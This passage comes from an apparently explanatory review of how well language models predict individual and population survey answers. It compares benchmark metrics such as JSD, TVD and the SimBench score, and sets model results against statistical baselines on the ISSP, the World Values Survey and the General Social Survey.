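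Because the formula subtracts the means and divides by the spread, it ignores errors in both. In the earlier example, 40, 50 and 60% of people in three countries answered yes and the model returned 70, 72 and 74%. The correlation is a perfect 1. Lin's concordance correlation coefficient, which Choi and colleagues use to compare relationships between variables, also takes these errors into account:

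concordance = 2 × covariance ÷ [variance of x + variance of y + (x̄ − ȳ)²]

For the three countries it is about 0.05.

A correlation calculated across different questions can be high even if the model has no information about the respondents, because some questions get higher answers than others from nearly everyone. Ahn and colleagues found a correlation of 0.77 between the average human answer and the average GPT-4.1 answer over 133 questions. When they subtracted each question's human average from both sets of answers, the predictions accounted for only 4.4% of the differences between people.

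An average also hides the spread of answers. The example population has a mean of 2.85, so a model that always answers 3 nearly matches the mean but misses all the disagreement between people. *Beyond Averages* (2026) found that models can look good on averages yet match the distribution of answers less well than a simple reference distribution does. It calls evaluation by means alone "actively misleading".

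### The SimBench score

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, combined 20 datasets, including the ISSP and the ESS, and wanted a score with a clear zero point. They start from the total variation distance (TVD):

TVD(P, Q) = ½ Σ |pₖ − qₖ|

This is the share of the model's answers that would have to change to match the human distribution. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) describes it as an EMD in which every move between options costs the same. For the constant model it is 0.65. The SimBench score compares this with the distance for a uniform guess U, which gives every option the same share:

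S = 100 × (1 − TVD(P, Q) ÷ TVD(P, U))

A perfect match scores 100 and a uniform guess scores 0. In the example, the uniform guess has a TVD of 0.20, so the constant model's score is 100 × (1 − 0.65 ÷ 0.20) = −225.

The formula would divide by zero if people's answers were evenly spread, so Hu and colleagues divide by the average TVD of the uniform guess over the whole dataset. Suppose that average is 0.35, close to the overall figure in SimBench. The constant model then scores −86 on this question, while the uniform guess scores 43 because opinion here is unusually even. Uniform guesses score below zero on more lopsided questions and average zero over the dataset. A score for a single question is therefore hard to interpret on its own. Even the average score is relative to the uniform guess, which is easier to beat than predictors fitted to real survey data.

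The best model in the study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8 out of 100. Its average JSD was 0.057, so the same predictions would score 0.94 on 1 − JSD.

### Why 0.38 and 0.74 cannot be compared

Individual accuracy in SocioBench and "simulation accuracy" in Jian and colleagues' test are different measures, so their scores would not be comparable even on identical data. The best models in SocioBench have an individual accuracy of about 0.38, while the best model in Jian and colleagues' test, GLM-4-9B, has a simulation accuracy of 0.74. The same model's individual accuracy in SocioBench was 0.356. The two tests also use different surveys and profiles.

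In the five-option example, a model that gives option 2 to 85% of people and draws from the true shares for the rest has an individual accuracy of 33% and a 1 − JSD of 0.74. A uniform guess, which uses no knowledge of people, has a lower accuracy (20%) but a higher 1 − JSD (0.96). On a more lopsided question, with true shares of 90, 8, 1 and 1%, a uniform guess has a 1 − JSD of 0.63. A 1 − JSD of 0.74 is therefore much worse than a uniform guess on the first question but better than one on the second.

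The number of options also affects the scores. If researchers merge the two "agree" options in the example and the two "disagree" options, the shares become 45, 25 and 30%. The constant model's accuracy then rises from 35% to 45% and its 1 − JSD from 0.56 to 0.65, even though its answers have not changed.

Accuracy is hard to compare between topics because the chance of guessing correctly depends on the number of answer options. In Wang and colleagues' results, GPT-4o is right 44.3% of the time on citizenship and 36.7% on social networks, while random guessing would be right 25.9% and 18.7% of the time, respectively. The model beats chance by about 18 points on both topics, so most of the apparent difference comes from the answer scales. The questions in Jian and colleagues' test have between 2 and 10 options, so their average also combines questions that are easier and harder to guess.

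Two studies that use the same dataset and formula may not be comparable. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) warns that its GlobalOpinionQA results cannot be compared with those of other studies, because it selects questions and constructs the model's distributions differently.

### Survey weights

So far, pₖ has been the share of respondents who chose an option. The share of the population may be different, because some people are less likely to be selected or to take part. Survey programmes correct for this with weights, which count people from under-represented groups more heavily:

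pₖ = total weight of the respondents who chose option k ÷ total weight of all respondents

Suppose graduates make up 20% of a population but 40% of the respondents. If 60% of graduates and 30% of other people support a policy, support among respondents is 42%. Weighting each graduate by 0.20 ÷ 0.40 = 0.5 and everyone else by 0.80 ÷ 0.60 = 1.33 brings it to 36%, the figure for the population. The weights would not change the result if graduates and other people were equally likely to support the policy.

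Benchmarks differ in whether they apply survey weights. Hu and colleagues apply them where they can, including for the ESS, and so does *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of Asian public opinion. Jian and colleagues use unweighted shares, as do Chen and colleagues, who checked the effect of weighting on the US General Social Survey and the World Values Survey. Weighting changed the human distributions by a JSD of at most 0.0003, while the gaps between models and people that they set out to explain were 0.04 or more.

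The choice of weights therefore cannot explain those models' errors. It could still matter when estimating public support for a policy, because JSD changes very little when answers shift slightly. If the share answering yes to a yes-or-no question changes from 40% to 42%, the JSD is only about 0.0003. Weights may also have larger effects in surveys where the people who respond differ more from those who don't.

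Weights matter less within narrow groups. If they correct only for age and sex, all women aged 18–24 in a country have the same weight, which cancels out of the formula. Weighting matters more when researchers average across groups, because a simple average gives a small group as much influence as a large one. Similarly, an unweighted average of individual accuracy is the accuracy for the people in the benchmark, while a weighted average estimates the accuracy for the population they came from.

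## How often does a model pick the answer a given person gave?

In 2025, Wang and colleagues ran SocioBench on 14 models released in 2024 or the first half of 2025. Averaged over the ten topics, the models picked the respondent's exact answer between 33.35 and 38.52% of the time, compared with 22.14% for random guessing. On a 60-question ISSP questionnaire, the best of these models would match about 23 of a person's answers, and random guessing about 13. A model from 2026 has since reached 40.4% on the same questions and respondents.

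Wang and colleagues write that models reach 30–40% accuracy in "complex survey scenarios", but they do not define the phrase. The questions are ordinary survey questions, such as the one about voting. The scenarios are probably complex because the model has to predict an answer from 44 to 47 traits, many of them irrelevant to the question, for people in dozens of countries.

### Larger models do somewhat better

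Three models effectively tied for first in the 2025 test: DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B (38.52%), GPT-4o (38.51%) and Llama-3.3-70B (38.41%). DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B is a version of Llama-3.3-70B with extra training on the written reasoning of another model, DeepSeek-R1. The extra training raised its score on this benchmark by only 0.11 points.

Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series provides the clearest evidence on how size affects accuracy, because its models differ mainly in their number of parameters, the values a model learns in training. Accuracy rose from 33.35% with 7 billion parameters to 36.03% with 32 billion and 37.24% with 72 billion, a gain of 3.9 percentage points for a roughly tenfold increase in size. Size is a poor predictor of accuracy when comparing models from different series. GLM-4-9B scored 35.60%, about the same as Gemma-3-27B (35.51%) and the much larger Mixtral-8x22B (35.73%).

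Some of the difference in accuracy between models may come from how varied their answers are. On a sample of questions about family and health, Llama-3.3-70B concentrated its answers on a few options even more than the respondents did, while Qwen3-32B spread its answers more evenly. Common answers are the most likely to be right, so Llama-3.3-70B's 2.75-point lead over Qwen3-32B may come partly from favouring them rather than from modelling people better.

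### Models from 2026

Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *General Decision Models*, reran SocioBench on the same 277,500 question–answer pairs. Two of them, Jia Wang and Zhongyu Wei, also worked on the original. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored highest, at 40.41%, in "thinking" mode, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

This average counts every question equally, while the original SocioBench average counts every topic equally. The score is 40.3% when calculated the original way, 1.8 points above GPT-4o's. Without thinking, DeepSeek-V4-Flash gets 37.8%, slightly less than GPT-4o, which came out in 2024. Small models have made more progress. Qwen3.5-4B reached 36% with thinking, about the same as Qwen2.5-32B, which is eight times its size.

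Duan and colleagues were mainly interested in "decision models", which choose among fixed options without writing any text. The commercial decision model Jev scored 37.69% and averaged half a second per answer, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash with thinking averaged 212 seconds. The researchers also trained a decision model, SII-Decision-27B, to immediately give the answer that a language model reaches after reasoning. An early version scored 39.87%.

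Current models may score higher than any of these. Duan and colleagues tested two GPT-6 models on other tasks but not on SocioBench, where they used DeepSeek's V4-Flash rather than its V4-Pro. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) covers Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, but compares their answers with those of groups, not individuals.

Further training can also help an older model. In *CommunityBench*, Lin and Wei (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on the preferences of Reddit communities. The trained model simulated SocioBench respondents more accurately than prompting alone did.

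Still, the rise from 2025 to 2026 is small, and general difficulty with multiple-choice questions doesn't explain why. In thinking mode, DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 79.7% right on Duan and colleagues' own collection of multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, which covers fields such as medicine and law. Those questions have a correct answer that a model can know or work out, whereas a profile may not contain enough information to determine what the person thinks.

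### Why some topics score higher

All 14 models in the 2025 test were most accurate on citizenship, where GPT-4o had the highest score, 44.30%. Wang and colleagues contrast this with 36.16% on health, but that score came from a different model, Llama-3.3-70B. GPT-4o scored 35.33% on health.

They think the likely cause is that the models' training data contain more text about some topics than others. They infer this from different models doing well on the same topics, and did not measure the training data. A simpler explanation is that all the models answered the same questions, and the questions on some topics have fewer options or more agreement among respondents.

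The following table shows how far GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V4-Flash (with thinking) exceed random guessing on each topic. Scores are percentages, and differences are in percentage points.

| Topic | Random guess | GPT-4o | Above guessing | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Above guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizenship | 25.9 | 44.3 | 18.4 | 45.4 | 19.5 |
| Religion | 20.8 | 40.8 | 19.9 | 42.4 | 21.6 |
| Role of government | 23.6 | 39.9 | 16.2 | 39.9 | 16.2 |
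| Family | 21.6 | 39.1 | 17.6 | 42.9 | 21.4 |
| Work | 23.0 | 38.9 | 16.0 | 41.9 | 18.9 |
| Environment | 23.2 | 37.1 | 13.9 | 38.3 | 15.1 |
| Social networks | 18.7 | 36.7 | 18.0 | 40.0 | 21.3 |
| Social inequality | 20.3 | 36.6 | 16.4 | 36.8 | 16.5 |
| National identity | 23.0 | 36.4 | 13.3 | 37.9 | 14.9 |
| Health | 21.2 | 35.3 | 14.1 | 37.4 | 16.2 |
| Average of topics | 22.1 | 38.5 | 16.4 | 40.3 | 18.2 |

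Citizenship is also the topic on which random guessing is most often right. After subtracting the guessing rate, both models do best on religion, and social networks, seventh in GPT-4o's raw scores, comes third. Across the ten topics, the correlation between the guessing rate and GPT-4o's accuracy is 0.61, but it drops to 0.24 without citizenship. The number of options therefore explains much of citizenship's lead but little of the differences among the other nine topics.

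Religion probably benefits from leakage, since the profile includes the person's religious affiliation.

The guessing rate also doesn't reflect how much people agree. Suppose 70% of people give the most common answer to one four-option question, and 35% give the most common answer to another. A random guess is right 25% of the time on both, but a model that always gives the most common answer is right 70% of the time on the first and 35% on the second.

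Accuracy in other surveys depends heavily on the questions. In the World Values Survey, questions about ethical values have ten options on average and those about social values have 3.2, according to Jian and colleagues. Random guessing is therefore right about 10% of the time on ethical values and about 30% of the time on social values. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues report that GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy in LLM-S³ ranged from 10% on one dataset to 86% on a survey of household energy use.

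The most direct evidence comes from *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026). It tested how well GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 could predict the answers of 500 members of the LISS panel, which surveys the same Dutch households repeatedly. The models did best on questions that had few options or where people's answers varied little.

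Jia and colleagues also ran a test that SocioBench lacks, giving the model the question but no information about the person. GPT-5.4 still matched 47.8% of the answers. Adding 34 background traits, such as age, income and household type, raised this to 50.7%. Adding a summary of the person's earlier survey answers, together with the earlier answers most relevant to the question, raised it to 53.1%. Gemini 3 Flash did slightly better, matching 51.5% with background traits and 53.6% in its best result.

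Nearly all of GPT-5.4's accuracy therefore came from predicting the answers people tend to give, and the traits added only about three points. The profile should help more in an international benchmark, because it names the country. The Dutch scores are also not comparable with SocioBench's, because the questions differ and many have only two options. But they show that random guessing is easy to beat. Even a random forest, a statistical method fitted to real survey answers, was slightly more accurate than language models in *Llms, Virtual Users, and Bias* (2025).

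These findings don't rule out an effect of training data. Both models in the table are weakest, relative to guessing, on national identity and the environment, and the number of answer options can't explain that. To explain it, researchers would have to compare each topic's score with the share of people who gave the most common answer, and then with the amount of text on the topic in the training data.

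### Thinking, justifications and sample size

Thinking mode made little difference in the 2025 test. It raised Qwen3-8B's average by 0.51 points, to 34.48%, and Qwen3-32B's by 0.89 points, to 35.66%. Scores on some topics changed more. On family questions, Qwen3-8B gained 2.7 points and Qwen3-32B gained 2.5, but Qwen3-8B lost 2.1 points on citizenship.

The gain from thinking was larger and more consistent with the 2026 models. Thinking added 3.2 points for Qwen3.5-4B and 2.5 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and it helped both models on every topic, but it also raised Qwen3.5-4B's average time per answer from 7 to 103 seconds.

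Asking the models to justify their answers slightly lowered accuracy, and Wang and colleagues suggest that writing the justification may interfere with the decision. The models were in thinking mode with and without the justification, so they had already reasoned about the answer before they justified it. The loss could still affect rankings, since Qwen3-32B scored 36.36% without justifications, which would have put it ahead of Qwen2.5-32B if that model's score had stayed the same.

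Scores on single topics changed more than the overall average when the sample grew. With an increase from 5,000 to 20,000 respondents, Llama-3.1-8B's average rose only from 34.21% to 34.32%, but its score on family rose from 31.89% to 33.19%. Differences of about one point between topics may therefore be due to which people were in the sample.

### Results from the World Values Survey

In WorldValuesBench, Zhao and colleagues score only the pooled answers, so they do not report how often models match individuals. They use the normalised earth mover's distance, where 0.2 is just under one step on a five-point scale.

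The models date from 2023. GPT-3.5 Turbo got within 0.2 on 27 of the 36 questions, Mixtral-8x7B on 26, Vicuna-7B on 9 and Alpaca-7B on 4. In the same order, the models got within 0.1 on 12, 6, 2 and 0 questions. Vicuna and Alpaca did worse than a baseline that gives every rating an equal share.

Zhao and colleagues also removed the three traits (country, urban or rural residence, and education) from the prompt. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mixtral did worse without them, but the two smaller models did better. The smaller models apparently could not use the information, and it may have distracted them.

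Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys*, measured individual accuracy on this survey using 100 respondents and 16 questions about gender, politics and religion. Each respondent's profile had about 20 traits, including decade of birth, region of birth and social class. The researchers counted how often the model gave the person's exact answer and how often it at least matched whether the person agreed or disagreed.

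| Model | Gender: exact / right side | Politics: exact / right side | Religion: exact / right side |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40% / 66% | 41% / 73% | 28% / 52% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40% / 66% | 37% / 69% | 33% / 59% |
| Llama 4 | 33% / 65% | 35% / 69% | 33% / 58% |

On a question with two "agree" and two "disagree" options, random guessing matches a person's exact answer 25% of the time and lands on the same side (agree or disagree) 50% of the time. GPT-4o-mini does barely better than guessing on religion but clearly better on politics.

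Two of the study's examples show why both measures are useful. A Protestant woman with a low level of education agreed that being a housewife is as fulfilling as working for pay, and the model answered "strongly agree". That is not an exact match, but it correctly places her on the agree side. A man born in the 1970s agreed that university matters more for a boy than for a girl, but the model answered "strongly disagree", an error that would reverse a conclusion about his views.

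Asking the models to reason step by step did not consistently improve their accuracy. Llama 4's exact accuracy rose from 33% to 42% on gender but fell from 35% to 32% on politics, and GPT-4o-mini's did not change on either topic. Yu and colleagues did not test models specifically trained to reason, so this result does not conflict with the gains Duan and colleagues found in 2026.

The test used a small sample of 100 people. When the researchers repeated it with 200, exact accuracy on politics and religion changed by up to three points, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The study therefore shows that these models were far from accurate, but it can't be used to rank them reliably.

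### Could the models have seen the answers?

The models' training data may have included the survey results, a problem called contamination. A contaminated model would do well on old surveys because it had memorized the results, but worse on a new one.

The training data could contain individual records or only published summaries, such as a table showing how many Germans attend church. Recalling an individual record would be difficult, because the model would have to match a long profile to one row of numbers in a data file. An accuracy below 40% shows that the models have not memorised the records as a whole, but they may have memorised some of them. If a model had memorised 5% of the answers and got 35% of the rest right by other means, it would score just over 38%.

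Published summaries are a more likely source. They would help the model choose a country's most common answer, which also raises individual accuracy. Whether this is a flaw depends on the benchmark's purpose. A country's majority view is legitimate background information, but if it comes from the same survey that the benchmark uses, the score will overstate how well the model can predict a survey that hasn't been carried out yet.

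For seven topics, Wang and colleagues tested Llama-3.3-70B on both the survey wave in SocioBench and the one before it.

| Topic | Earlier survey | Later survey | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 43.70% (2005) | 38.80% (2015) | −4.90 |
| Health | 38.64% (2011) | 36.16% (2021) | −2.48 |
| Social inequality | 37.09% (2009) | 35.73% (2019) | −1.36 |
| National identity | 39.41% (2003) | 38.19% (2013) | −1.22 |
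| Environment | 34.69% (2010) | 35.97% (2020) | +1.28 |
| Role of government | 37.91% (2006) | 39.19% (2016) | +1.28 |
| Religion | 39.31% (2008) | 41.26% (2018) | +1.95 |
| Average | 38.68% | 37.90% | −0.78 |

The average is higher for the earlier surveys, but almost entirely because of the topic of work. Without that topic, the difference is 0.09 points. Wang and colleagues conclude that there is no systematic drift over time. Contamination might still make the earlier surveys easier, because older results have had more time to appear in articles and textbooks.

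The similar averages do not show that the models are free of contamination. Llama-3.3-70B's training data run to December 2023, and nearly all of these surveys were public by then, so the model could have seen the newer results as well as the older ones. If both had leaked equally, the averages would be just as similar. The questionnaires also changed between waves. Without the guessing rates for the earlier surveys, it is impossible to say whether, for example, the 2005 questions about work were easier.

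The Dutch study doesn't settle the question either. Its three models came out in late 2025 and 2026, so their training data may well extend past the dates of the test answers, which are from 2023 and later. Jia and colleagues chose 2023 to separate each person's earlier answers, which the models could use, from the later ones they had to predict.

A cleaner test would take a model whose training data end before a survey's results come out, and compare its accuracy on questions asked in both that survey and an older one. The ISSP's 2023 survey would suit this, because its data came out only in February 2026. Researchers would have to use the same countries, the same answer options and equally detailed profiles for both waves. They would also have to check whether people's views had changed, since a model that never saw the old results may still do worse on the new survey because its knowledge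 is out of date.

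## Is the model better than a simple statistical guess?

GPT-4o's 16-point lead over random guessing in SocioBench may come largely from picking popular answers, as the Dutch test in the previous section suggests. Chen and colleagues point out that neither SocioBench nor WorldValuesBench compares its models with a predictor fitted to real people's answers. The scores therefore don't show whether a simulated respondent adds anything to a table of past answers. Such a table would be easy to make for SocioBench, because the ISSP files hold the answers of more than 470,000 people outside the benchmark's sample.

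### Four stronger baselines

The simplest baseline predicts the most common answer to each question for everyone, whatever their profile. Researchers find that answer in one set of respondents and test the prediction on another, because testing a method on the people it learned from would reward memorisation. Chen and colleagues split the respondents into two halves, fitted every baseline on one half, and tested the baselines and the language models on people from the other half. Another common method is five-fold cross-validation, in which researchers divide the respondents into five parts, fit the baseline on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until they have tested it on every part.

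A demographic lookup predicts a person's answer from their profile. For the World Values Survey, Chen and colleagues' lookup finds the people in the fitting half with the same country, education level and age group, and returns their most common answer. If there are fewer than 20 such people, it falls back to everyone from that country, and if necessary to everyone who answered the question. For the US General Social Survey (GSS), it starts with people who share the person's degree, race, sex and political views, then falls back to degree and race alone. Without the fallback, the lookup would often rely on three or four people, whose most common answer may be due to chance.

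The lookup treats each combination of traits separately, so what it learns about graduates aged 30 tells it nothing about graduates aged 50. Logistic regression shares this information. For every answer option, it gives each trait a weight, adds up the weights for the person's traits to get a total sₖ, and turns the totals into probabilities:

P(option k) = exp(sₖ) ÷ Σ exp(sⱼ), summed over all options j

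Basic logistic regression assumes that a trait multiplies everyone's odds of agreeing with a statement by the same factor. It would miss a case where a degree makes liberals more likely to agree and conservatives less likely.

A random forest can find such combinations. It combines the predictions of many decision trees, 300 in Chen and colleagues' version, each trained on a different random sample of the data. Each tree sorts people into groups using a series of questions about their traits, such as whether they are over 50 and then whether they have a degree, and bases its prediction on the answers of the people in the same group. Because a forest is so flexible, it can fit chance patterns rather than real ones when it has little data.

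### The test by Chen, Zhu and Zheng

Chen and colleagues used 10 questions from the GSS, on subjects such as abortion, gun permits and trust in banks, and 16 from the World Values Survey (WVS). The GSS respondents took part between 2016 and 2024, and their profiles listed seven traits, including political views and party. The WVS respondents came from 63 countries, and their profiles listed five traits: country, age group, sex, education, and urban or rural residence.

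Four models predicted the answers of about 100 people per question. One prompt asked for a single answer. The other asked for a probability for each option, and the researchers counted the option with the highest probability as the model's guess. Each model answered every prompt twice. The table shows accuracy in percent. The random-guess row is calculated from the number of options.

| | GSS, single answer | GSS, probabilities | WVS, single answer | WVS, probabilities |
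|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.7 | 58.3 | 17.0 | 26.9* |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.3 | 58.9 | 23.6 | 27.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.6 | 50.9* | 17.9 | 18.2* |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 56.9 | 58.2 | 24.9 | 26.7 |
| Demographic lookup | 58.9 | 58.9 | 38.8 | 38.8 |
| Random guess | 39 | 39 | 15 | 15 |

\* At least 40% of the replies were unusable, and the score covers only the rest.

On the GSS, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, only ties with the lookup (a difference of −0.1 points, 95% confidence interval −2.8 to 2.2). Logistic regression did better than both, at 62.2%, and the random forest got 58.3%. The comparison also depends on the order of the answer options. Reversing it raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy from 58.7% to 60.6%, which would put it above the lookup but still below logistic regression.

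On the WVS, all the models trail the lookup by 14 to 22 points with the single-answer prompt, and Haiku barely beats random guessing. Asking for probabilities helps, but Sonnet still trails by 11 points. Counting unusable replies as wrong would lower Haiku's score with that prompt from 27% to 16% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 18% to 3%.

Exact-match scoring explains little of the gap, although it favours the lookup, which always returns the most common answer, over a model that varies its answers as people do. On the GSS, the two Claude models changed their answer between the two runs only 1 to 3% of the time, and the probability prompt removes the problem by taking the most likely option.

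The long answer scales are a more likely cause. Eleven of the 16 WVS questions have ten options, and real answers often cluster on one of them, as in the earlier example of American men and religion. A lookup finds these peaks in the data, but a model has to predict where they are. Chen and colleagues think that the models map each profile to a stereotyped "typical" answer, which would also explain why the models exaggerate differences between groups (discussed in a later section).

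### Near misses and probabilities

If the models mostly miss the peaks by a step or two, they should do better on scores that give credit for close answers. The next table compares Claude Sonnet 4.6, which gave no unusable replies, with the demographic baseline. Lower scores are better, except for accuracy.

| | GSS, Sonnet | GSS, baseline | WVS, Sonnet | WVS, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, single answer | 56.3% | 58.9% | 23.6% | 38.8% |
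| Mean absolute error, in steps | 0.60 | 0.54 | 1.84 | 1.74 |
| Log-loss | 0.84 | 0.81 | 1.88 | 1.85 |
| Brier score | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.74 |

Sonnet and the other three models are worse on all of them. Chen and colleagues correctly conclude that the models still do worse than the baseline with partial credit, but partial credit shrinks the WVS gap a great deal. Sonnet has about 40% fewer exact matches than the baseline, yet its average error is only 6% larger. The error comparison slightly favors the models, because the baseline returns the most common answer rather than the median.

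How far Sonnet falls behind the baseline depends on which probability score is used. On the WVS questions, a forecast that gave every option an equal share would have a log-loss of about 1.99 and a Brier score of about 0.85. Sonnet achieves roughly four-fifths of the baseline's improvement over that forecast on log-loss, but only a third on the Brier score. One possible reason is that a baseline fitted on small groups gives rare answers almost no probability, which log-loss penalizes more heavily. Either way, "11 to 22 points less accurate" overstates how far the models are from people's answers.

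### Is the comparison fair?

The comparison may be unfair to the models, because the baselines learn from real answers to the same questions. The WVS baselines could draw on answers from about 46,000 people, while the models were given no examples, although their training data may have included published results. A lookup also requires someone to carry out the survey first, and simulated respondents are supposed to avoid that expense.

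How much this matters depends on how many real answers a baseline needs. In *Llms, Virtual Users, and Bias*, language models and random forests predicted the answers of 384 people to 30 yes-or-no questions from the WVS, using traits such as age, religion and country. The best language models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, were both right 71% of the time. A random forest fitted on 1% of the survey, about 940 people or 15 per country, did just as well (71.6%). Its accuracy rose only to 73.4% with 5% of the survey and 74.9% with 95%. The gap between the language models and the random forest is much smaller than the gap in Chen and colleagues' test, which fits the idea that long scales cause much of the problem there.

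A finer estimate comes from Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, who gave 1,052 Americans the GSS and other questionnaires. In a 2026 revision they added tests with Claude Opus 5.5 and a statistical classifier made of decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the ones before it. The classifier predicted a person's answer to one GSS question from their traits and their answers to the others. Its accuracy depended on how many other participants' answers to the target question it learned from:

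| Participants | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 | 841 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 57.6% | 60.9% | 66.9% | 69.8% | 71.2% | 72.6% |

Claude Opus 5.5 scored 69.3% with similar information about each person but without anyone else's answers to the target question. Its general knowledge therefore helped as much as answers from nearly 200 real respondents. This is an advantage for a researcher who has no data, although a survey of 200 people is small.

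Having only five or seven traits to work from limits every method, not just language models. When Park and colleagues provided only five traits (age, sex, race, ideology and party), Claude Opus 5.5 was right 60.4% of the time and the classifier 62.1%. They also trained another language model, Qwen3.5-27B, on participants' answers with the same five traits, and it was right 62.2% of the time. These three very different methods were within two points of each other, which suggests that the traits limited their accuracy. The results also show that the tie on American questions holds for newer models than those Chen and colleagues tested. They don't show whether Opus 5.5 would close the gap on the WVS, because all the participants were American.

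Longer profiles help statistical methods too. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026), logistic regression on demographic traits got 47.0%, hardly more than always giving the most common answer (46.6%). A random forest that also used people's other survey answers got 58.3% after learning from about 960 respondents. The best language model, Qwen3.5, got 52.1% without learning from any of them. The language models' average accuracy was slightly higher than the forest's on how competent people thought the political parties were (67.2% against 66.3%), but 12 points lower on relations between Taiwan and China. Language models have a clearer advantage with material that does not fit in a table, such as the long interviews by Park and colleagues, covered in the section on remedies.

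The main comparison pools all the questions, and the gap on the WVS is far larger than its margin of error. For Sonnet's single answers, the confidence interval runs from 12 to 18 points below the lookup. Resampling whole respondents rather than single answers barely changed the intervals. On the GSS, the sample is too small to rule out that the best model is a point or two better than the lookup. A hundred people per question is also too few to judge single questions, and the WVS test has only about 23 question–answer pairs per country.

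Whether the comparison is fair depends on what data the researcher already has. It is fair for filling in answers that some respondents skipped, because the other respondents' answers are available. It is also fair for repeating a question in a country that has asked it before. Park and colleagues tested the second case with the public GSS from 2022, two years before their own survey. Giving everyone the most common answer from 2022 matched 56.3% of the participants' answers, less than a point below the 57.2% matched by using the most common answer among the participants themselves.

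If nobody has asked a question or surveyed a country before, researchers have no lookup to compare the model with, and a lookup fitted on the finished survey would be an unfair standard. They can still use weaker baselines. *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) predicts answers from how similar the questions are in meaning, assuming that people answer similar questions alike. The three language models it tested generally beat this method, but in one case the baselines caught up once 20% of the responses were known.

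*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* reports that its simulator predicted the answers of groups, rather than individuals, more accurately than simple statistical methods. On questions left out of its training, the simulator had an average total variation distance of 0.045 from the real answers, compared with 0.051 for a statistical model based on demographics and 0.056 for the national figure. However, its training included other questions from the same survey families.

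Simple statistical methods can also be the better choice for planning a study. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) rated 37 language models on how well their simulated respondents preserved properties of the real data, such as answer distributions and the correlations between questions. The best model scored 0.81. A copula, a statistical method that can generate artificial respondents with realistic combinations of answers, scored 0.82 after being fitted to other people's answers. The paper recommends such methods for estimating the sample size a study needs, and accepts language models for a first check of an effect's direction.

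### How accurate could a perfect model be?

A score of 60% is better than it sounds, because no method could reach 100%. *Large language models and surveys*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes human outcomes as "rarely predictable", and people do not always give the same answers twice. When Park and colleagues had participants repeat the questionnaires after two weeks, they gave their original answer 81.25% of the time on 177 GSS questions.

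The researchers use the participants' own consistency, 81.25%, as the practical upper limit. They divide a model's accuracy by this figure and call the result normalised accuracy. In the 2024 version, GPT-4o with an interview matched 68.85% of the answers, which gives a normalised accuracy of 0.85 (68.85 ÷ 81.25). With only demographic traits, it scored 0.71.

These numbers look high partly because the scale doesn't start at zero. On the 132 questions that Park and colleagues also compared with the public GSS, participants were consistent 78.8% of the time, so giving everyone the most common answer (57.2%) already has a normalised accuracy of 0.73. A more informative measure takes both ends into account:

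share of the gap closed = (model − most common answer) ÷ (retest − most common answer)

Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58.6% on these questions when given demographic traits, which closed 6% of the gap. With an interview, it scored 68.2% and closed 51% of the gap.

A model's accuracy can exceed retest consistency, however, if the model predicts the answer a person usually gives. Suppose a woman would say "agree" on 80% of occasions and "neither" on 20%. She would repeat her own answer 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, but a model that always predicts "agree" would be right 80% of the time. Accuracy exceeded retest consistency on some questions in Park and colleagues' study, including marital status, where GPT-4o's normalised accuracy was 1.02.

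The interval between the two surveys also matters. People may remember their answers after a short interval, which makes them look more consistent, and some will have changed their minds after a long one. Because people change their minds, *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) treats human retest figures as a lower bound on how reliable the answers are. Its GSS figures come from interviews two years apart. Park and colleagues think their own two-week figure is, if anything, too high. They compared it with published estimates from GSS panels that separate measurement error from real change. The correlation between their participants' first and second answers averaged 0.81 over 131 questions, while the published reliability averaged 0.73. The difference may be because participants remembered their answers or because they filled in the questionnaire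 online.

The limit also depends on the type of question. Participants repeated 88% of their answers to two-option questions, 72% on ordered scales, and 57% on 44 personality questions with five options each. The limit would probably be lower still on the ten-point scales of the WVS, so the lookup's 38.8% there may be closer to the maximum than it looks. The ISSP and the WVS normally interview each person only once, so researchers can't calculate the limit for the international benchmarks. If people in some countries answer less consistently than in others, even a perfect model would score lower there.

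## How well do models reproduce the answers of whole populations?

A model can match the answers of a whole population while being wrong about many individuals, because its errors about individuals partly cancel out. The match is worse when more of the error is shared across the population, since shared error doesn't cancel.

On a numerical scale, the model's error for each person has two parts: an error b that it makes for everyone in the country, and an error uᵢ that varies from person to person. With n people:

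error in the country's average = b + (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) ÷ n

If the individual errors are independent and average zero, the second part has a standard deviation of s ÷ √n, where s is the standard deviation of the individual errors. With 685 people and an s of 3 points on a scale from 0 to 10, that is about 0.11 points. Adding more simulated respondents reduces it further but does not change b. If b is the same in every country, the model still ranks the countries correctly even though all its averages are wrong, but differences in b between countries can make the ranking wrong too.

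### One answer or a set of probabilities

In the test by Chen and colleagues, the reply format strongly affected how well models matched the distribution of human answers. The table shows the average JSD between the models' pooled answers and the human answers for the single-answer and probability prompts (lower is better).

| | GSS, single answer | GSS, probabilities | WVS, single answer | WVS, probabilities |
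|---|---|---|---|---|
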